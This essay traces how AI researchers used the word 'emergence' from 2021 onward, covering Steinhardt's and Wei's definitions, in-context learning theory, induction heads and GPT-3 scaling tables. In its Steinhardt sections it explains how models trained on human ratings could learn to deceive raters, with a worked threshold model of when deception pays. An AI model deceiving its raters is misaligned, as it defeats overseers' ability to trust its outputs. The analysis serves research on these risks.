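In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (March 2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues wrote of "the emergence of BERT", meaning only that BERT had arrived. Their argument still centers on size. Larger models use more energy and need more text than anyone can check. Web text also over-represents some people. GPT-2's training text, for example, came from pages linked on Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67% of Reddit's US users were men. Developers who collect more text than they can describe create what Bender and colleagues called "documentation debt", which leaves people harmed by the data with little recourse. The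 paper also cited evidence that attackers can extract personal information more easily from larger models.

The Stanford paper stressed uncertainty about what comes out of training, while the uncertainty here is about what goes in. The proposed remedy is therefore for developers to budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much text as they can document.

Bender and colleagues also disputed that the models had much ability that needed explaining. They held that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when a model does well on tests of understanding. In their view, the model strings together pieces of language according to how they combined in its training text, and readers supply the meaning. As evidence they cited experiments in which models had succeeded by exploiting accidental cues in the tests. These results are a good reason to distrust those tests, but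 they don't establish that no language model understands anything. Bender and colleagues also argued on theoretical grounds that a model trained only on the form of language has no access to its meaning. Some participants at the October workshop had doubted that the question of understanding mattered much for performance, and brought up a man who won the French Scrabble championships without speaking French.

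Most of the paper's argument about risk holds whether or not models understand language. Skewed training data, leaked addresses and fluent text that nobody is accountable for do harm in either case. One of the paper's examples is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's translation system turned his "good morning" into "attack them". If models do understand language, a reader would have to give up the claim that work on them misdirects research on language understanding.

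*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, December 2021) cited the Stanford report, but it too used "emerge" only in its everyday sense. It listed 21 risks, named a mechanism for each group of risks, and marked 11 risks as already observed and 10 as anticipated. All four kinds of malicious use, including fraud and disinformation, were among the anticipated risks.

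Several of the harms they described are greatest when training has succeeded. Prejudice and overreliance are two examples, and neither depends on the model doing something new. A model that accurately reflects its training text will reflect the prejudice in it. In one study they cited, GPT-3 likened "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of test cases. They also argued that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on it.

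Weidinger and colleagues came closest to discussing emergence in an example from 2017, in which two programs learned to negotiate with each other. The original experimenters wrote that the programs had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design", which describes emergence in the induced sense without using the word. But Weidinger and colleagues deliberately left out risks that would need capabilities "several step changes beyond the state-of-the-art". This lets a reader check the evidence for each risk separately, but it also makes their list of little use for understanding abilities that do not exist yet, where emergence matters most.

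The table lists the six papers by date. This selection cannot show how common each sense was in 2021; that would require a count across a defined body of papers.

| Paper | Sense of "emergence" | Role in the risk argument |
|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues, February 2021 | Scale sense, with growth described as predictable | Small. Open-ended inputs and misuse matter more |
| Bender and colleagues, March 2021 | Everyday sense only | None. The argument relies on costs, training data, documentation and accountability |
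| Caron and colleagues, April 2021 | Untargeted sense, in contrast with other designs and training methods | None. The paper has no risk argument |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, September 2021, apparently revised in 2022 | Untargeted, unanticipated and scale senses together | Large. It is the reason for scanning models for unknown abilities |
| Weidinger and colleagues, December 2021 | Everyday sense only | None. The argument relies on named mechanisms and observed harms |
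| Power and colleagues, January 2022 | Word not used. The ability comes with longer training | None in the paper, though the safety agenda used the result as an example |

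## How emergence came to mean qualitative change with scale

On 18 October 2021, two months after the Stanford report, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published Jacob Steinhardt's commentary on it. Steinhardt thought the report had chosen the right two words, emergence and homogenization, but had not fully worked out their implications, and he changed the meaning of "emergence" to do so.

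### Steinhardt's new definition

He quoted the report's definition, that behaviour is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed", and said it better fits a self-organizing system. Such systems tend to produce emergent behaviour, so in his view the report had described a common source of emergence rather than emergence itself. Drawing on Anderson's title, "More Is Different", he defined emergence as the idea that qualitative changes in behaviour arise from varying a quantitative parameter.

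The two definitions classify some simple cases differently. A logistic regression gets its weights from data, so it counts as emergent under the report's definition, but making it bigger doesn't produce a qualitative change. Steinhardt later listed operating systems as an example of emergence, because they arose only once computers had become fast enough to make them necessary and to run them. But programmers write operating systems explicitly, by hand, so these systems don't count as emergent under the report's definition.

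In the version of 18 August 2021, which was current when Steinhardt wrote, the report's definition went on to call emergence a source of anxiety about "unanticipated consequences". Steinhardt quoted this as "unintended consequences". He may have been quoting an earlier draft. The two words differ in meaning, since a drug's listed side effects are unintended but anticipated. The difference doesn't affect his argument, because he set the definition aside, but anyone who copied the definition from his commentary would have lost its only reference to foresight.

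### The argument from slow institutions

Steinhardt called phase transitions the "companion" to emergence. He wrote that emergent behaviour often, but not always, appears quickly at some threshold. His evidence for quick changes was grokking and GPT-3's arithmetic, which appeared with a 30-fold increase in model size.

He expected new behaviours to keep appearing, sometimes quite suddenly, and some of them to be dangerous. An ability to hack could enable new kinds of misuse before anyone had time to respond. He also expected systems to become deceptive as they got better at strategic planning and more aware of their surroundings. Developers were increasingly training models on human ratings, and a model can sometimes get a good rating by misleading the rater.

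Judging from past examples, he estimated that a new ability takes between 6 months and 5 years to go from nascent to ubiquitous, while institutions often take years or decades to respond to a new technology. He argued that homogenization slows them further, because developers derive their models from enormous collections of text, images and code that are hard to change. By the time a problem is obvious, society may already depend on the models that have it. He concluded that people should think a decade ahead and start immediately by forecasting progress, looking for dangerous behaviour in existing systems and working on ways to prevent it.

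Much of this argument needs neither sudden jumps nor Steinhardt's definition:

| Step | If every ability grew smoothly | Under the report's own definition |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models will do new kinds of things | Still holds, because gradual change can end in something new | Doesn't follow. Training could induce the same behaviour at every size |
| Some of those things will be dangerous | Still holds | Follows in part. Training can induce unwanted deception in a model of any size |
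| Abilities spread faster than institutions respond | Still holds | Doesn't depend on the definition |
| Some dangers will come without warning | Mostly fails | Follows only where nobody has tested for them |
| People should prepare now | Still holds, with less urgency | Follows for existing models, less clearly for future ones |

The new definition adds a prediction about future models. If larger models do new kinds of things, even a perfect examination of today's models would leave doubt about what the next ones will do. That conclusion requires the behavior to be new, but it holds no matter how gradually the change happens.

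The sudden appearance of an ability matters because regulators get no early warning. Suppose an ability becomes widespread in three years, and regulators need eight years from first seeing it to put rules in place. People will then live with it for five years without rules. If a weak version had appeared two years earlier and regulators had started then, the gap would have been three years. Suddenness therefore lengthens the gap, but slow institutions would leave one even if the ability emerged gradually.

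Steinhardt had little evidence for the speeds he compared. He based his estimate of how fast abilities spread on a few cases. One of these, few-shot learning, came with plenty of warning, since the first hint appeared in 2018, three years before the ability was widespread. His examples of slow institutions were the responses to the coronavirus pandemic and global warming. The full policy response to the pandemic took over a year, which would be quick enough for many abilities in his range. Governments have been slow to act on global warming despite decades of warning, so it is not clear that earlier forecasts would have helped much.

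The claim about homogenization is also open to dispute. Steinhardt pointed out that known biases in the models remained unfixed. This shows that the biases were hard to fix, but not that sharing models made them harder to fix. Sharing a model also spreads any fix made to it.

### Four examples and a prior

Steinhardt (2022), in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, published on 11 January, separated emergence from phase transitions, which he had earlier called companion ideas. He used "emergence" for any qualitative change that arises from an increase in scale, and "phase transition" only where the change is sharp. Enough uranium, packed densely enough, starts a nuclear reaction, which meets both definitions. A larger population gradually lets more people give up farming for other work, which is emergence but not a phase transition. The definition of emergence now referred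 to "scale" instead of "a quantitative parameter", so melting ice, where the parameter is temperature, no longer fits it very well.

He gave four examples from the history of machine learning:

- **Learning from data.** Warren Weaver suggested a statistical approach to translation in 1949, but IBM didn't publish its first statistical translation model until 1988. IBM used a collection of 2.87 million sentences. A gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, in 2021 dollars.
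- **Deep learning.** Simpler methods tend to beat it when data and computing power are scarce, but it pulls far ahead when they are plentiful.
- **Few-shot learning.** GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do new tasks from prompts, though nobody had explicitly trained them to.
- **Grokking.** A network trained for much longer could suddenly solve problems it had not seen.

The Stanford report also treated the rise of machine learning as a case of emergence, but because the algorithm learns from examples how to do a task, not because storage became cheap, which was the reason in Steinhardt's essay.

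Steinhardt's four cases don't have much in common. In the first two, better hardware changed which methods were worth using. Only the third is about what larger models can do, and the fourth is about training time. Steinhardt called all four phase transitions, even though he had just reserved that term for sharp changes and he described machine learning as taking over gradually during the 1980s and 1990s. He dated the four to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and inferred that trends would break more and more often.

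Four dates chosen by one person are weak evidence that anything is speeding up, especially since recent events come to mind most easily. Steinhardt acknowledged in a footnote that his list probably suffered from selection bias and recency effects, though he expected the point to hold for a more careful list and offered to bet on further phase transitions. In an appendix, he called extrapolation from four data points "pretty sketchy".

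In the appendix, he tried to make up for the shortage of cases by asking how common emergence is in other sciences. He wanted a prior, an estimate made before looking at the evidence from machine learning. He considered biology the closest parallel because evolution, like training, combines simple parts in complicated ways. A fruit fly's eye, for example, needs 16,000 cells just to barely make out objects. He reported that examples like this had shifted his view about as much as the four from machine learning.

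But a collection of striking cases doesn't show how often an increase in quantity brings a qualitative change. Biology also has many cases where it doesn't, such as a potato growing heavier, and nobody lists those. The appendix gives good reason to expect some qualitative changes with scale, but very little reason to expect one from the next tenfold increase in model size, and even less to expect a dangerous one.

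Steinhardt thought that pure extrapolation of trends defeats itself if one of the trends is that trends break, but he didn't regard the future as unknowable. In *More Is Different for AI*, his summary of the essay series, he argued that well-chosen experiments on current systems can reveal a lot about future ones. He also used thought experiments to anticipate abilities that no existing system had, in *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor* (Steinhardt, 2022) and *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes* (Steinhardt, 2022), which followed on 18 and 26 January. The first of these described emergent capabilities as ones "not explicitly designed or intended" that come simply from scaling, which combined the report's idea of unplanned behaviour with scale.

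### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

In February 2022, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used scaling laws to raise a similar concern. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), they argued that large models combine a highly predictable loss with specific abilities that nobody can predict. They compared this to the weather, which is harder to forecast for a single day than for a whole season. They used the phrase "abrupt, specific capability scaling" and did not formally define emergence. In one of their examples, from Google, the share of generated programs that worked rose from 6% to 13% when the model doubled in size, after improving very little over the previous hundredfold increase.

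Ganguli and colleagues argued that predictability attracts investment, because a company that can forecast what it will get for its budget takes less of a risk. In their example, larger language models guessed people's film ratings more accurately, and extending the trend suggested that a model would need 800 trillion parameters to match the best specialised system. That is over 4,000 times the size of GPT-3, so a company would know not to try. Unpredictability discourages investment, since the same company can't be sure what else its model will be able to do. Steinhardt had argued that institutions would be slow, and the argument about investment added a reason to think that developers wouldn't wait for them.

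In their main experiment on harm, they asked language models to predict whether defendants in a Florida county would reoffend, though they believed nobody should use a language model for this. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm. When the prompt mentioned race, the share of non-reoffenders who the model wrongly predicted would reoffend was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92.

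Ganguli and colleagues presented this as a case of "abrupt emergence", but they also reported that the racial disparity rose smoothly once models reached about 12 billion parameters, and that the toxicity of the models' text rose smoothly with size. The result better supports the familiar point that developers can't test every use of a general model, which is true even when models change smoothly with size. For example, players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic.

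Most of their policy proposals don't depend on abrupt jumps either. They wanted governments to pay for computing power so that academics could study large models, and they wanted developers to hire "red teams" to attack a model and find its faults before release. They also called for better tools to search for unknown abilities, and for experiments with outside oversight and regulation. Only their last proposal, a systematic study of abrupt jumps, requires that some exist. In their own experience, jumps happened in "only a minority of tasks" but were not especially rare.

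### Wei and colleagues narrow the term

In June 2022, Wei, Tay and 14 colleagues from Google, DeepMind, Stanford and the University of North Carolina turned "emergence" into a technical term in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They began with a general definition, which they described as adapted from Steinhardt's January essay and rooted in Anderson's article: "Emergence is when quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior." They then narrowed it for language models, calling an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...".

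The narrower definition compares smaller models with larger ones, so it excludes cheap storage and grokking, two of Steinhardt's four examples. It treats a qualitative change as the difference between lacking an ability and having it, which in practice means scoring near chance and then well above it. It also excludes gradual change. Wei and colleagues wrote that performance stays close to random until a critical threshold and then rises substantially, and they equated this with a phase transition, whereas Steinhardt had used separate terms so that emergence could also be gradual.

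Wei and colleagues also added unpredictability to their account of emergence. They reasoned that small models lack these abilities and "thus" nobody can predict them by simply extrapolating from small models. This is strictly correct, since extending a flat line only gives a longer flat line. But in their abstract, they call emergent abilities "an unpredictable phenomenon", which is a much broader claim. Abrupt changes can be predictable. Ice melts abruptly, for example, but anyone who has seen it melt can predict when it will happen again. Another measurement might likewise make a jump in ability predictable. Wei and colleagues found a possible candidate in the loss, which was already improving on six tasks while the scores were still near chance. However, they could not use it to predict where the scores would rise.

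In their paper, the prospect of new abilities is mainly a reason for more research. They call dozens of tasks that the largest models still failed "prime candidates for future emergence". They leave out the earlier argument about slow institutions. In a short section on risk, they cite the Stanford report, Steinhardt's commentary and Ganguli and colleagues, and sensibly acknowledge that problems such as bias and toxicity matter whether or not they fit the definition of "emergent". They also acknowledge that research on emergent abilities encourages people to build larger models, so the risks that grow with size deserve attention even when they grow smoothly.

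Steinhardt's usage then moved closer to that of Wei and colleagues. In *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023), he repeated his definition, recommended their collection of examples, and called emergent properties "by nature discontinuous", though a year earlier he had said that only some of them were. He did not accept that they were unpredictable. He argued that good candidates to appear next include abilities that existing models lack and that would lower training loss, and complicated strategies that are about to start working better than simple ones.

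The same essay contains something that his 2021 commentary lacked, a mechanism by which deception could appear suddenly. Suppose raters give a good honest answer 6 points out of 7, a deceptive answer that they fail to catch 6.5, and a deceptive answer that they do catch 1. If a model can get away with deception with probability p, it earns on average

6.5p + 1 × (1 − p)

by deceiving. This is more than 6 only if p is greater than about 0.91. A model that would succeed 90% of the time never tries, and one that would succeed 92% of the time always does. Developers who tested the weaker model would see no deception at all, and might wrongly conclude that it was no good at it.

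Steinhardt pointed out that the real change would be less sharp, because the chance of success varies between questions. The calculation also assumes that training finds the highest-scoring strategy, which it may not. The threshold depends on the raters as well as on the model. If raters gave 3 points instead of 1 when they caught deception, the threshold would drop to about 0.86, and a model could start to deceive without any change in its size or skill.

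### What the report already contained

One could object that the scale sense didn't replace anything, because it was in the Stanford report from the start. Bommasani and colleagues wrote of "surprising emergence which results from scale" in the introduction and made the same connection in the abstract. Steinhardt took the example of in-context learning from their report.

The definition did change, although the objection is right that the idea was already there. In the phrase "emergence which results from scale", scale is one possible cause of emergence. If emergence already meant a change that results from scale, the phrase would be redundant. According to the same passage, in-context learning was emergent because nobody had specifically trained GPT-3 for it or anticipated it. Steinhardt made scale, previously a cause of emergence, part of its definition. In-context learning satisfies both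 definitions, so the change is easy to miss.

The two definitions give different results in other cases. If training gives every model, large or small, the same prejudice against some group, that prejudice is emergent under the report's definition and a reason for caution. It isn't emergent under Wei and colleagues' definition, so a regulator who used that definition and looked only for emergent risks would overlook it.

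### What citations can show about influence

Wei and colleagues said they had adapted Steinhardt's definition, so he certainly influenced the wording. Their reference list shows that they consulted his 2021 commentary on 13 April 2022 and his January essay on 20 May, a few weeks before their own paper appeared.

It is harder to say where they got the idea. Three of the 16 had co-written the Stanford report, including its lead writers, Liang and Bommasani, so those three would have known without Steinhardt that scale can bring new abilities. The paper cites Huberman and Hogg's 1987 work on AI systems for the term "phase transition", and Ganguli and colleagues for the claim that nobody can predict performance on certain tasks in advance.

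Ganguli and colleagues cited the Stanford report but neither Steinhardt's commentary nor his January essay. They may have arrived at the idea of abrupt abilities on their own, but the missing citations are weak evidence of that, and they did cite *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which Steinhardt had co-written. They also wrote that the field was building a plane as it took off, which resembles Steinhardt's warning about having to fix a rocket as it took off, though the image is too common to prove borrowing.

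Citations reveal even less about where other researchers got the word. A researcher who cites Wei and colleagues may have taken it from their definition, their graphs or a conversation, and may have used it in the same way before reading them. Counting how often each sense occurs before and after June 2022 would show whether usage changed, but not what would have happened without Steinhardt. GPT-3's results had been public for two years by then, and Anderson's slogan for fifty, so either could also have influenced usage.

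## Theory and experiments on how in-context learning arises

The Stanford report used in-context learning as its main example of emergence because, it said, nobody had specifically trained GPT-3 for it or anticipated it. OpenAI's own papers only partly support the first claim, and they contradict the second.

### What OpenAI's researchers expected

More than a year before GPT-3, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* and speculated that a large enough language model would learn to "infer and perform the tasks demonstrated in natural language sequences". If a web page contains a French sentence followed by its English translation, the model has to predict the translation along with the rest of the text. A model that predicted all text perfectly would therefore also translate perfectly, even if nobody had told it which words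 were the translation.

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" describes training data meant to cover as many subjects as possible, so that it would contain demonstrations of many tasks. The researchers collected about 8 million documents by following links from Reddit. In one of the demonstrations printed in the paper, a speaker who hates the word "perfume" finds it "somewhat better in French", and gives "parfum". To test translation, the researchers put example pairs of English and French sentences in the prompt.

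GPT-2's developers were surprised that it could translate some French into English, because they had removed pages in other languages from its training text. It scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while the best system that had learned without paired translations scored 33.5. When the developers searched the training text for French, they found only 10 megabytes in 40 gigabytes, or about one part in 4,000.

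Radford and colleagues published their speculation with their results, so some of it may be hindsight. This doubt doesn't apply to GPT-3, because Brown and colleagues started from the GPT-2 results. They also noted that a single passage of text sometimes repeats a small task several times, as a vocabulary list does.

GPT-3's developers foresaw in-context learning, so it was not emergent in the sense of being unanticipated by developers. Bommasani and colleagues may have meant that most of the field did not foresee the ability or its strength. The claim that nobody trained GPT-3 for in-context learning is more defensible, since the training objective did not specify any task, but OpenAI's researchers had chosen GPT-2's training text partly for the tasks it was likely to contain.

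### Inferring a hidden concept

Three months after the Stanford report, Percy Liang, one of its lead writers, co-wrote a theory of how in-context learning could arise. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) started from the fact that a document usually keeps to one pattern. A Wikipedia biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. They called this pattern the document's concept. The text never states the concept, but a model that infers which one is likely will predict later sentences better.

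A prompt provides evidence about a concept in the same way. Their example lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". The probability of any continuation is an average over all the concepts, weighted by how likely each one is given the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

Suppose there are only two concepts, so that the integral becomes a sum of two terms. In a "nationality" text, a name followed by "was" leads to the person's nationality with a probability of 0.8. In an "occupation" text, the probability is only 0.1. Suppose also that 10% of the training documents are nationality texts. Without any examples in the prompt, the probability of "Polish" after "Marie Curie was" is

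0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17

An example that gives a nationality is eight times as likely in a nationality text as in an occupation text, so each one multiplies the odds on the nationality concept by eight:

| Examples in the prompt | Probability of the nationality concept | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 17% |
| 1 | 47% | 43% |
| 2 | 88% | 71% |
| 3 | 98% | 79% |

The examples don't teach the model where Curie came from. They only shift weight towards a concept that it had already learned.

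This calculation leaves out an awkward feature of real prompts. In an actual biography, "German" is hardly ever followed by "Mahatma Gandhi", so every join between two examples is misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's best guess still becomes the right one as the number of examples grows, provided that each example reveals more about the concept than the joins obscure. If θ* is the right concept and each example has k tokens, the following must hold for every rival concept θ:

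KL₁(θ*‖θ) + KL₂(θ*‖θ) + … + KLₖ(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

Each term on the left measures how much the two concepts' predictions differ for one token of the example. The right-hand side bounds the error that comes from the start of an example and from the separator before it. Longer examples add terms on the left and none on the right, so the task becomes easier to identify. The proof assumes that the model has learned the patterns of its training text perfectly and that this text includes the prompt's concept.

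To test the theory, the researchers generated 1,000 artificial documents, about 10 million tokens, from five concepts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples in the prompt, transformers (the type of network behind GPT-3) with 4, 12 and 16 layers answered correctly 60%, 81% and 85% of the time. A 4-layer transformer trained on only one concept, or on random sequences, did not learn from the examples. Learning from examples also failed in a 4-layer transformer when the prompts came from five concepts that were not in its training data.

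That last failure bears on whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or only recognized old ones, a question Brown and colleagues had left open. They thought the answer might vary by task. Translation clearly had to be learned in pretraining, while unscrambling words or using made-up ones seemed more likely to be learned from the prompt. Xie and colleagues explain recognition well, but not how a model could learn something new.

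Two other results fit the theory less well. In the two-concept calculation, the order of the examples makes no difference, but in the experiment, reordering the same four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. GPT-3 is similarly sensitive to order. Xie and colleagues also reported that larger networks learned better from prompts even when their loss was the same, which would matter for the scale sense of emergence. The evidence for this is weak, because the 12-layer and 16-layer networks they compared had the same loss but accuracies with overlapping margins of error (81.2 ± 7.1 and 84.7 ± 3.4).

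Later theorists used weaker assumptions, according to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023). One 2024 analysis limits the error to at most log(N)/τ, where N is the number of components in the data mixture and τ is the context length. Doubling the context length halves this limit, while squaring the number of components only doubles it. This helps explain how a model can identify one task among a huge number from a fairly short prompt.

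### The kind of data that produces it

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) disputed the idea that models merely draw on examples from their training. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence had eight drawings, each followed by its label, and then a ninth for the network to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either memorize the labels or look back for the same character earlier in the sequence.

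Memorizing didn't help in the test because it used characters that were absent from the network's training data. Two such characters were randomly labelled 0 and 1, and the network was given four drawings of each before having to label another. Guessing would be right half the time. Networks could do much better than that only if, in their training data, the same character appeared several times close together (called "burstiness") and there were many different characters, each of them rare. In-context learning also grew stronger when a character could have several labels and when its drawings varied more.

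All these conditions make memorizing harder or looking back more useful. Ordinary language meets them too. An unusual surname may appear ten times in one news article and then not again for thousands of pages, and many words change meaning with context.

In most experiments, the networks that were good at using the context were bad at remembering labels. They could do both when a few characters were very common and most were rare. Chan and colleagues made the frequency of the character at rank x proportional to 1/x^α. The best value of α was about 1, at which the tenth most common character appears a tenth as often as the most common. Natural languages have roughly the same skew, but the researchers warned that the best value might differ with other training methods.

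Chan and colleagues also found that recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, never beat chance on the new characters. But a recurrent network did best in Xie and colleagues' experiment, with an accuracy of 96%, so in-context learning does not require a transformer. The two tasks are very different, and neither is much like predicting ordinary text. Chan and colleagues trained their networks only to label the last drawing in each sequence.

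In some of their runs, the networks first learned to use the context and then moved back towards memorizing. This is the reverse of grokking, and it means that a test partway through training can detect an ability that the finished model has lost. Berti and colleagues list this transience, along with vulnerability to shifts in the data, among the main findings about in-context learning.

### Induction heads

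Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for the mechanism inside the network that produces in-context learning. A transformer contains many attention heads, components that select which earlier tokens to draw information from. The paper focuses on induction heads, which continue patterns. If A came before B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely.

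This takes two heads in different layers. The first records, at each token, which token came before it. The second, the induction head, finds a token whose record matches the current token, and raises the probability that the token it found comes next. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, this helps a model complete the name "Dursleys", which has appeared several times. It makes the model worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times before.

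Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In the networks they analysed with more than one layer, out of 34 in total, this gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in a short period early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token, so a gap of 0.4 means that this probability is typically about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. Networks with one layer, which cannot contain the pair of heads because it spans two layers, developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

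Two things that appear together may have a common cause, so the researchers also intervened on the networks. They changed the architecture so that a single layer could do what normally takes two. One-layer networks then acquired in-context learning, and deeper ones acquired it earlier than before. The researchers also removed heads from trained networks and found that in small attention-only networks, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

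The evidence for large models was much weaker. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 training snapshots of each large model, and they did not remove any heads from these models. They acknowledged that another change at the same moment, such as the network first learning to combine its layers, could have produced both the heads and the improvement.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the removal test to models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Without their induction heads, the two smaller models predicted artificial sequences no better than chance, while the largest did far worse than before but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little or no difference. This is good causal evidence, but the task suits pattern-matching particularly well.

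Other heads also matter for tasks such as translation. Some heads produce a "function vector", a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), which covers models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, reports that these heads are distinct from induction heads, although the two are correlated. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which deal with abstract relations between items, and treats their output as a kind of function vector. Olsson and colleagues' suggestion that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size now looks too simple.

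Their results also complicate the scale sense of "emergence". By their measure, in-context learning was about equally strong in models of many different sizes. Brown and colleagues instead measured how well a model does a task after reading examples, and found that larger models often gained more from the examples. Whether in-context learning varies with scale therefore depends partly on which of the two a researcher means by the term.

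Some researchers would say that finding a mechanism makes an ability more emergent. Berti and colleagues, following Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, ask whether a simple internal circuit accompanies the ability, whether changing the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit explains the behaviour well enough that one can ignore the individual parameters. Induction heads in small networks meet the first two conditions, but it is less clear that they meet the third.

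### Is the evidence in the training data?

Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, proposed a harder test, under which an ability is emergent only if the model had no training data for it. GPT-2's French surprised its developers but fails this test because the training text contained translations. Rogers and Luccioni also considered a weaker test, under which an ability counts as emergent if the developers were unaware of the data. In that case, they wrote, training a language model is "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web".

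They knew of no ability that had passed the harder test. Outsiders can't check commercial models whose training data is secret. For open models, Rogers and Luccioni thought researchers still lacked a method for relating a given output to the amount and kind of evidence in the training text. Writing new test questions doesn't solve this, because a new question may closely resemble an old one. Brown and colleagues had searched GPT-3's training text for their word-unscrambling puzzles and found mostly palindromes such as "kayak = kayak". A search like that can rule out copied answers, but it can't rule out training on similar puzzles.

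Chan and colleagues' experiment shows that the result of Rogers and Luccioni's test depends heavily on what counts as evidence that a model learned an ability from its training data. Chan and colleagues stressed that their networks had never seen the test characters, while Rogers and Luccioni cited the experiment for the opposite point, that in-context learning appears only after training on sequences built like the test sequences. Both descriptions are accurate, because the characters were new but the format of the sequences was familiar. If any related text counts as evidence, it is hard to see how a model trained on much of the web could pass the test. If only near-copies count, GPT-3's unscrambling may have passed already. Rogers and Luccioni did not say where to draw the line. They are right that learning from data should be the default explanation, but an ability that has not passed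 their test may still go well beyond anything in the data.

They also cited Lu and colleagues (2023), who attributed the supposed emergent abilities of 18 language models mostly to in-context learning. If that is right, in-context learning could explain dozens of apparently separate surprises, because a model that can pick up a pattern from a prompt can do many tasks that nobody listed in advance. This would not mean that the training data contained those tasks, and in-context learning would still need an explanation. Some risk would also remain, since users can supply examples of a harmful task as easily as of a harmless one.

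Researchers now have better tools for this question than they did in 2024. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces a model's outputs back to its training text, which runs to trillions of tokens. But finding related text doesn't prove that it influenced the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also retrieves similar passages instead of calculating the effect of removing a training example, because that calculation is intractable for a model as large as the one it describes.

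*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) comes closer to identifying causes. The method adjusts one copy of the model to make a given output more likely and another to make it less likely, then compares their losses on the training samples. Its results agreed closely with experiments that retrained models from scratch. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) describes a model that exposes traces of its training as it makes each prediction, though so far only for single tokens, not whole documents.

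A test for emergence based on training data attribution would need different attribution methods to agree, and they may not. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that one type of method can give an incomplete view of what influenced a model, and that people acting in bad faith could choose whichever type supports their claim. For example, someone who wanted to call an ability emergent could pick a method that finds little influence from the training data.

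All these methods are also better at finding evidence than at proving that none exists. The surest proof would be to remove everything related to an ability from the training data, retrain the model and see whether the ability returns. The two controlled experiments did something like this on a small scale, with different results. Chan and colleagues' networks could handle characters that were not in their training data, while Xie and colleagues' network failed on new concepts.

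### How far an explanation changes the label

In-context learning is still emergent in the sense of being induced by training rather than designed. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in trained networks that nobody had designed to contain them. A complete theory would not change that, but it would weaken the inference from "nobody designed this" to "nobody can understand it", on which the Stanford report's argument about risk relied. Researchers can already find part of the mechanism in models of a few billion parameters and switch it off.

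An ability stops being emergent in the sense of "unanticipated" once people come to expect it. Anyone who trains a large language model today expects it to learn from prompts, and Chan and colleagues' results give developers some idea of which other kinds of data might produce the same ability. But developers can foresee a general ability without foreseeing each use of it. GPT-2's developers, for example, predicted that it would pick up tasks from its training text and were still surprised by its French.

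Whether in-context learning was untargeted depends on how one defines the task. Translation was untargeted, because the training objective does not specify it. But the objective does reward a model for using the earlier part of a text to predict the later part, and Olsson and colleagues remarked that this is, in a sense, just what people design such models to do. On that description, in-context learning was targeted. Olsson and colleagues also noted that in-context learning makes a model's behaviour after a long prompt harder to anticipate, a problem that knowing the mechanism would only partly solve.

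## Measurements of abilities across model sizes

The case for sudden abilities relies mostly on graphs of test scores against model size, the best known of which shows GPT-3's scores on arithmetic. Brown and colleagues tested models of eight sizes on 2,000 addition problems for each number of digits, with 50 solved problems in the prompt. An answer counted only if it was exactly right.

| Parameters | Two-digit addition, % right | Three-digit addition, % right |
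|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.15 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.45 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.30 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.75 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.90 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 |
| 175 billion | 100.0 | 80.4 |

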